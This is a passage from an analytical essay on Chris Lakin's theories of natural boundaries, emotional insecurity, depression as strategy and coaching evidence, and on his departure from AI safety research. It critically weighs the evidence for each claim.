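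If Lakin's explanation is right, the visitor may not have misunderstood anything. The hosts couldn't directly move the visitor's legs, but they could penalise disobedience, and people ordinarily call that "controlling". Giving in may have been a sensible response. Under the theory, it looks like a mistake because "control" means something no host can do. A reader of *How I turned doing therapy into object-level AI safety research* described a similar power in schools and workplaces, which penalise people for dropping out until they get used to consenting to things that make them unhappy.

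### Insecurity as the underlying cause

Lakin then extended the explanation from physical to emotional dependence. If you badly need people to like you, you will feel you have to make them like you, and so have trouble respecting their boundaries. If you can't bear people's dislike, you will have trouble defending your own boundaries, because some people get angry when you do.

Lakin defines emotional insecurities as unconscious predictions that "I need others to do certain things or be certain ways" in order to feel, for example, loved or accepted. Someone who becomes very anxious whenever another person is angry with them probably predicts, roughly, that they can feel okay only if others aren't angry. In romance, people commonly predict that they can feel loved only if one particular person loves them. People don't normally put these predictions into words, but Lakin expected that they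 eventually could with a skilled practitioner of somatic therapy, which works through attention to bodily sensations.

In Lakin's view, such predictions often begin as reasonable responses to a young child's physical dependence on its parents for food and protection. In some societies, parents who disliked a child could let it starve or even kill it, and a child doesn't know which society it was born into. Fear of a parent's dislike is therefore an early warning of physical danger. "You probably owe your life to them," Lakin wrote of emotional insecurities. For many adults, the first step is to become more independent, physically and financially, so that one person's dislike no longer threatens them. Lakin thought this was possible for most readers, though not for everyone. After that, the remaining emotional predictions can be unlearned.

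This reverses the order in which Lakin had been teaching. Lakin now thought that a person who was no longer excessively insecure could learn about boundaries in two minutes and then apply them "basically perfectly forever". Lakin also thought that much of Nonviolent Communication, a method for talking about feelings and needs without blame, was an overcomplicated explanation of natural boundaries. In Lakin's view, it missed what makes people good at avoiding conflict, which is not being too insecure. The same complaint applies to Lakin's own six months of lessons. *rigorous wholesome happymaxxing* quotes a 2025 post on X in which Lakin made the point about self-help in general. Lakin argued that advice such as "Learn to set boundaries" gets causality backwards, because setting boundaries is a consequence of feeling secure.

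The failed lessons support part of Lakin's explanation. If even one person clearly understands the theory and still can't use it in a real conflict, understanding is not enough. But Lakin doesn't say how many pupils there were, describe their conflicts before and after the lessons, or compare them with people who had no lessons, so the lessons might have helped some people a little. The failure also doesn't show that insecurity was the cause. Lakin may have taught the theory badly, the theory may be of little practical use, or the pupils may have needed practice.

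The explanation may also be circular. If the main sign of an unconscious prediction is trouble with boundaries, the prediction can't independently explain that trouble. A better test would be to measure pupils' insecurity before the lessons, then see whether the more secure ones benefited more. Causation might run both ways, too. Someone who nervously says no to a friend and finds that the friendship survives may become more secure.

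Only two people commented on the LessWrong version of Lakin's February post. TeaTieAndHat largely agreed that insecurity makes boundaries difficult, but felt that this ought to be "Not Being a Jerk 101", something people learn as children. In TeaTieAndHat's example of a couple painting their shutters, you might persuade a partner whose favourite colour is blue to accept red, but you can't make them like red better. TeaTieAndHat thought it was harder to see that the same applies to whether people like you, and that one had to learn this "by practice". A need for practice would explain why the lessons failed about as well as Lakin's explanation does.

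The other commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied to Lakin's claim that the common mistakes are all failures to acknowledge natural boundaries. Nesov wrote that when boundaries leak, people should distinguish a commitment to repair them from a belief that they never leaked. This suggests that in some of these cases, a person who complains of someone else's control may have noticed a real leak. Lakin's psychological theory did not allow for such leaks, although his AI work did.

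By the end of the February post, the practical problem was how to unlearn an unconscious prediction. Lakin was "still figuring that out" and offered only some keywords: Coherence Therapy, memory reconsolidation, somatic therapy, and Focusing, the philosopher Eugene Gendlin's method of attending to vague bodily feelings until their meaning becomes clear. Lakin ultimately wanted to make unlearning all emotional insecurities "quick and easy", and promised to publish the next part on a personal blog, but was not sure it would appear on LessWrong.

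## Emotional learning and the end of the AI safety work, mid-2024 to 2026

By August 2024, Lakin was writing about having unlearned most of his insecurities. *I didn't have to avoid you; I was just insecure* (Lakin, 2024) addresses someone whose questions, such as "Why did you quit your job?", he had once felt forced to answer. When the two spoke again, the questions were much the same, but Lakin declined to answer some of them, once with a cheeky "No comment :)". According to the theory of natural boundaries, nobody could ever have forced him to answer. Lakin credited the change to this unlearning and wrote that he no longer encountered situations that made him anxious in that way.

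Gordon Seidoh Worley, another LessWrong writer, doubted this. Worley thought the questions were ordinary attempts to get to know someone, and that the refusals still sounded "defensive, insecure". Worley thought Lakin might have found a healthier way to cope with the anxiety, or a new way to suppress it. Lakin partly agreed that the questions were normal, but said that some context was missing and asked what Worley would have said instead. Worley suggested a polite non-answer such as "we got along as best we could", which Lakin thought was more avoidant than refusing.

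The replies alone can't settle this, since a secure person and an anxious one might both decline to discuss a former manager. It would help to know whether Lakin could have answered comfortably. He can't easily resolve Worley's doubt by introspection, because someone who has become good at not noticing anxiety will also report that it has gone.

Another reader asked how to become more secure, and Lakin replied, "basically memory reconsolidation", the process by which a reactivated memory can become changeable before the brain stores it again. Lakin's view that insecure people needed this depends on why they don't simply stop doing what makes them unhappy.

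### Depression as a strategy

Lakin's answer, published in November 2024, was that a lasting psychological problem is probably a "locally optimal strategy", the best option a person currently has although better ones exist. Lakin's main example is Jake, who was depressed for six months and felt horrible whenever he dealt with other people. The explanation has four steps:

1. **An emotional learning.** Experience has left Jake with an expectation, probably unconscious, that makes contact with people painful. It might be that he can feel all right only if they approve of him.
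2. **A strategy.** While he expects this, Jake can see people and feel horrible, or stay away from them. Depression keeps him away.
3. **Persistence.** If someone removed the depression and left the insecurity, Jake would go back to painful contact. He therefore has a reason, which he may not know about, to stay depressed.
4. **Unlearning.** Once Jake loses the insecurity, he can see people without feeling horrible. He no longer needs the depression, and it goes away.

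In Lakin's account, Jake lost his insecurities, and the depression had not returned in two years. Lakin reported similar patterns among clients, whose self-loathing was often a way to avoid conflict and whose lack of initiative was often a way to avoid being judged a failure. Lakin also reported that some clients made a lot of progress within weeks on problems they had had for years.

Jake's story fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Many episodes of depression end within months anyway, and contact with people may become less painful because the depression has lifted. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether the depression lifted before or after contact became less painful, and a story told afterwards is weak evidence of the order.

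Lakin admitted to having "no hard data" on how common such strategies are, and relied partly on a general argument that a problem would not have lasted for years if resolving it had no downside. This assumes that people usually find and make any change that would help them, but a person may not know that a better option exists or may have no way to reach it. One reader suggested that many long-lasting problems have a more mundane cause, bad genetic luck with "no obvious levers to pull". Lakin accepted that such conditions exist but thought they were a minority, and added that much of the trouble they cause comes from how people feel about them. He gave the example of a missing finger, which he thought would cause mostly social and emotional difficulties.

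Another reader had spent years unsuccessfully treating depression as an emotional problem until the right combination of medicines worked. This reader also distinguished the experience of depression from what people do in response to it. A person might stay at home as a strategy even if their low mood is not one. Lakin replied, "I did not say that depression is always a strategy for everyone." A third commenter pointed out that Coherence Therapy, one of Lakin's sources, recognises several types of depression, only some of them strategic, and that a book about the method mentions a purely biochemical type.

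Lakin's reply answers the charge of overgeneralising, but the theory still needs a way to tell the types of depression apart before treatment. Without one, every recovery after unlearning counts in the theory's favour, while any failure can be explained by saying that the depression was of another type or that nobody had yet found the right insecurity. Lakin said that it can be very hard to see what a problem is doing for someone, which may well be true but makes the theory harder to refute.

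### How reconsolidation is meant to work

Suppose a woman has learned that something terrible will happen if a colleague is angry with her. She could reason that she is safe, but Lakin's failed lessons on boundaries had suggested that this kind of understanding is not enough.

Therapies based on reconsolidation try to change the expectation itself. The therapist first helps the woman feel it, for example by having her recall a recent quarrel until the dread returns. While she feels the dread, she also thinks about something that plainly contradicts the expectation, such as how the colleague was furious last week but joking with her by Friday. If the theory is right, reactivating the old learning makes it briefly changeable, and the contradiction alters it before the brain stores it again.

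The usual account is that people get over a fear by learning a second, reassuring expectation that competes with the first. In that case, the old fear survives and may return under stress or in a new place. If reconsolidation has instead changed the original learning, the woman shouldn't need to keep reassuring herself, and the dread shouldn't return.

The laboratory evidence comes largely from simple fears, in which an animal or person learns to expect a shock after a signal. Researchers have weakened such memories in rats by giving them drugs soon after reactivating the memories. Results in people are more mixed. Some teams have reported lasting reductions in fear, but others repeated similar procedures and did not find the effect. There is good reason to think reactivated memories can change, at least in animals, but much less reason to think a conversation can reliably change a belief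 about other people that someone has held since childhood.

Recovery after coaching also doesn't show that reconsolidation caused it. The woman in the example might have learned something new in the ordinary way, or her colleague might have become kinder. The most useful evidence would be whether the dread is still gone months later in the situations that used to cause it. Lasting relief wouldn't prove that reconsolidation was responsible, but a quick return of the dread would count against it.

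### Being disliked

Lakin (2025), in *Social anxiety isn't about being liked*, applied the idea of a hidden strategy to social anxiety. Lakin suggested that anxious people are trying, successfully, to avoid being *dis*liked, although people often suppose that they badly want to be liked. Anxious people tend to stoop, make few requests and take few risks. This is a terrible way to win friends, but someone who never attracts attention seldom disappoints anyone or gets into a dangerous quarrel. Lakin compared this to a person short of money who turns down a risky bet with a high average return because going bankrupt would be much worse than missing a windfall.

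Lakin therefore advised people to become comfortable with the worst case by unlearning their aversion to being disliked, since trying harder to be liked would leave the fear in place.

Some readers thought the fear was often accurate. If you meet a hundred new people every day, it hardly matters if most of them dislike you, but if you have only twenty people to choose from, one influential enemy may turn the rest against you. This could be why so many people are most anxious as teenagers. It agrees with Lakin's earlier view that physical dependence can make insecurity useful. It also means unlearning the fear may be the wrong first step for a pupil in a hostile school, who might do better to find other company.

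Others questioned whether the explanation covered every case. One commenter on *Social anxiety isn't about being liked* suggested that some anxious people do seek approval, which might explain why some become people-pleasers and others withdraw. Another described feeling alarmed at Christmas, among friends and family who all liked them, as soon as everyone began talking loudly at once, which fear of being disliked doesn't easily explain.

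Later in 2025, in *Rewriting The Courage to be Disliked*, Lakin (2025) reviewed a popular Japanese self-help book that had anticipated much of this. The book explains emotions by their purposes instead of their causes. According to the book, a person may be depressed because it keeps them out of situations that feel unsafe now, whatever happened in childhood. Lakin thought this was one of the book's best ideas but was presented awfully, because the chapter's title, "Trauma Does Not Exist", puts off many of the people the idea might help. Lakin had also struggled to explain the idea. Listeners kept assuming he meant that a problem had been useful in the past, or to our evolutionary ancestors, when he meant that it was useful in the present. They stopped misunderstanding him when he began to say "locally optimal".

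The book also has a concept close to natural boundaries, called the "separation of tasks". It means asking who will bear the result of a choice and leaving the choice to that person. Lakin had read the book at least seven times in four years, so he probably first read it around 2021, before the conversations with a counsellor that he named as the origin of the theory. The book may have influenced the theory, although Lakin wrote that he had entirely missed the separation of tasks on his first four readings.

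In 2024, Lakin claimed that people could not "directly" control one another. When restating the natural boundaries in the review, Lakin changed "directly" to "fully". The new claim is easier to defend because it allows that other people have some influence over how we feel, but it also weakens the conclusion. If I can't prevent a partner's contempt from having some effect on me, it isn't obvious that my feelings are entirely my own task. A commenter raised a different problem, shared property, by asking whose natural task it is to vacuum a room in a house where two people live.

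According to the book, separating tasks will transform your relationships. Lakin objected, as he did to other self-help advice, that people need to feel secure first. If only one person could give you food, you would try hard to keep their favour, however well you understood the theory. He now reported that helping people to unlearn their insecurities had worked where explanation had failed, and that they began to separate tasks without being taught. In support, he linked to an interview with one man who had become more secure and had stayed so for at least eighteen months.

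That is a better result than the lessons produced, but we don't know how many people Lakin helped in this way or how many of them improved. Dozens of people, possibly hundreds, had objected to the idea of natural boundaries, and Lakin wrote that "Most objections seem due to emotional insecurity." His own objections to the book had faded along with his insecurities. But an insecure person can still be right about the vacuuming, and if Lakin treats disagreement as a symptom of insecurity, he has less reason to look for mistakes in the theory.

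A reader of the review saw a similar danger in personal relationships. People can look for the hidden purpose of their own problems, but when someone else does it, it "can easily become a tool of abuse". A domineering parent may insist on a false explanation and call any protest denial. Sometimes the hidden purpose is to avoid conflict with that parent, who then makes the problem worse by probing. The reader added that some people live among others who reward weakness and punish strength, so improving would do them more harm than good. This last point is consistent with Lakin's theory, but it places part of the problem outside the person.

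Lakin's later writing extended the theory to addictions. Lakin argued that people misunderstand themselves when they say they are addicted "to" scrolling, vaping or overworking, because the habit is a strategy. If so, willpower fails because it doesn't address the reason for the habit. Lakin summarized the idea in a comment as "Addictions are anesthesia", but admitted having no clear experience of addictions like heroin. This limit is important because someone who vapes to escape a painful feeling may also depend physically on nicotine, and would then have withdrawal symptoms even if the feeling disappeared.

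### Flaky breakthroughs

Lakin's theory predicts lasting change, so he had reason to care how often apparent cures last. In 2025 he wrote about "flaky breakthroughs", in which dramatic improvements from coaching, retreats, meditation or psychedelic drugs disappear a few weeks later. He thought they were common and had set some people back by years.

The evidence came from an attempt in early 2025 to list the best coaches in Lakin's part of Twitter. More than twenty got in touch, and Lakin asked each for the best evidence that clients' lives had improved. He hoped to hear, for example, that a man who had never dared to ask anyone out was in a happy relationship several months later. He mostly received testimonials that hardly mentioned such changes. One well-known coach had posted a video about a client whose procrastination could "completely dissolve". The coach told Lakin that he did not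 follow up with clients, because it would feel intrusive, and that he suspected those who had benefited less might not come back. Over the following year, Lakin searched several times for the website the client had been trying to launch and never found it. A retreat that called itself "data-driven" turned down a former participant's offer to track results for free.

Lakin revised the post for accuracy in February 2026, but it still contains no estimate of how many breakthroughs fade. The coaches volunteered, so they may not be typical, and their failure to keep records doesn't show whether their clients relapsed. Lakin did find that these coaches mostly could not know how well the methods they sell worked.

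One sceptical commenter had the impression that 90 percent of breakthroughs were flaky and that the rest brought moderate benefits at most. Another commenter, a coach with long experience, estimated that about half of the problems that return do so within three weeks, and nearly all within six to eight. The coach considered excitement a bad sign, because it suggests that the client has only understood something intellectually, and thought grief, surprise and relief were better signs. When someone asked whether the coach had tested this, the coach answered that other practitioners had noticed similar things.

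Some readers thought that Lakin was too hard on breakthroughs that fade. One compared them to a glimpse of the way out of a maze, which is useful even if you are soon back inside. Another described trying to cure a friend's fear of needles. The attempt seemed to fail, but about three months later the friend had blood taken without fear, shortly after a visit spent doing mildly frightening things like jumping off a rock into the sea. A follow-up would have recorded a success, but nobody could say whether the session, the visit or something else had caused it. Follow-ups are needed to find out whether a change lasts, but identifying its cause requires a comparison with similar people who had no help.

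In *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition*, Lakin imagined a personal trainer whose customers praise the intensity and fun of the sessions but never mention results. Lakin proposed that clients avoid practitioners who do not track lasting results, and pay more when such results come faster. Lakin's best guess was that people don't do this because they want something else, like those who say they want to get fit but choose the most sociable exercise.

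Lakin also sells coaching, so this standard applies to him. His evidence is better than a testimonial about an intense afternoon, since he looks for changes in behaviour and reports some that have lasted more than a year. But it consists mainly of selected successes, told by the clients or by Lakin. When a reader suggested using the posts to direct people to individual sessions, Lakin replied that people already approached him directly, that he had enough demand, and that he worried about the posts looking like advertisements. A coach with plenty of clients has less need to exaggerate and is also well placed to publish results for all of them, including those who did not improve.

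### Leaving AI safety

Lakin's AI work and his psychology work overlapped for some time. *What is autonomy?* appeared in October 2024, between the posts about unwelcome questions and about depression. In it, Lakin argued that boundaries make cooperation easier, since agents that don't need distance for protection can come closer and do more together. In his August post, he described much the same effect between two people, where being able to refuse a question meant he no longer had to avoid the person who asked it.

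In 2025 Lakin announced that Softmax, an AI company that had just become public, had funded his research. He called it "my favorite new AI company" but did not say which research it had funded. *What is autonomy?* thanks several people and organisations for research support, including the donor Blake Borgeson and the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning, but it does not name Softmax.

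Emmett Shear, who founded the video site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, runs Softmax. Adam Goldstein, another of its founders, had attended Lakin's workshop in February 2024. According to Softmax's *Who we are*, Goldstein had earlier studied signalling between cells in the biologist Michael Levin's lab, and is now a board member and "founder emeritus". The company works on what it calls organic alignment. Its founders hope that AIs will find a place in a larger whole while keeping their own identities, as cells do in a body. This probably appealed to Lakin, who had long used the cell as a model. But a membrane mainly explains how a cell stays separate, and Softmax also has to explain why cells work for the good of the body.

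Lakin gave a reason for leaving the field in a LessWrong comment that was online by the end of September 2025. He wrote that he cared about money and had found the work very hard to justify outside the frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, "so I stopped." Much of the non-profit work paid less than $120,000 a year. He also found it emotionally a bit hard to believe that AI safety mattered so much when it often did not pay. He was arguing that donors should raise the field's "minimum wage", which he thought would be worthwhile even if extra donations only doubled the incomes of people on existing projects. He expected some readers to reply that truly dedicated people would work for very little, and he disagreed.

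In the comment, Lakin did not say that he left because the research had stalled or because he found psychology more rewarding, though both may have played a part. The workshops had not produced a usable definition of a boundary violation, and he had come to doubt that such violations were fully objective. But he continued to defend the central idea. In *Rewriting The Courage to be Disliked*, he cited his posts on Markov blankets and causal distance as a more rigorous account of why people are autonomous, and mentioned the two workshops as part of the thinking behind his view. The Softmax money is consistent with the reason he gave for leaving, since a research grant need not amount to a lasting salary.

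Lakin had first brought an idea from psychology into AI safety, and in the review he used the AI work to support the psychology. That support is limited, because a Markov blanket describes what it would mean for outside influence to reach a mind only through the senses. It can't show how easily people can learn to be untroubled by what they see and hear, and Lakin's coaching depends on that.

AI still appears in Lakin's work. In October 2026, a line at the foot of *Social anxiety isn't about being liked* read "Finding bottlenecks for people making superintelligence go well". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. The line suggests that Lakin now wants to help the people working on this problem, rather than specify what an AI must leave alone.
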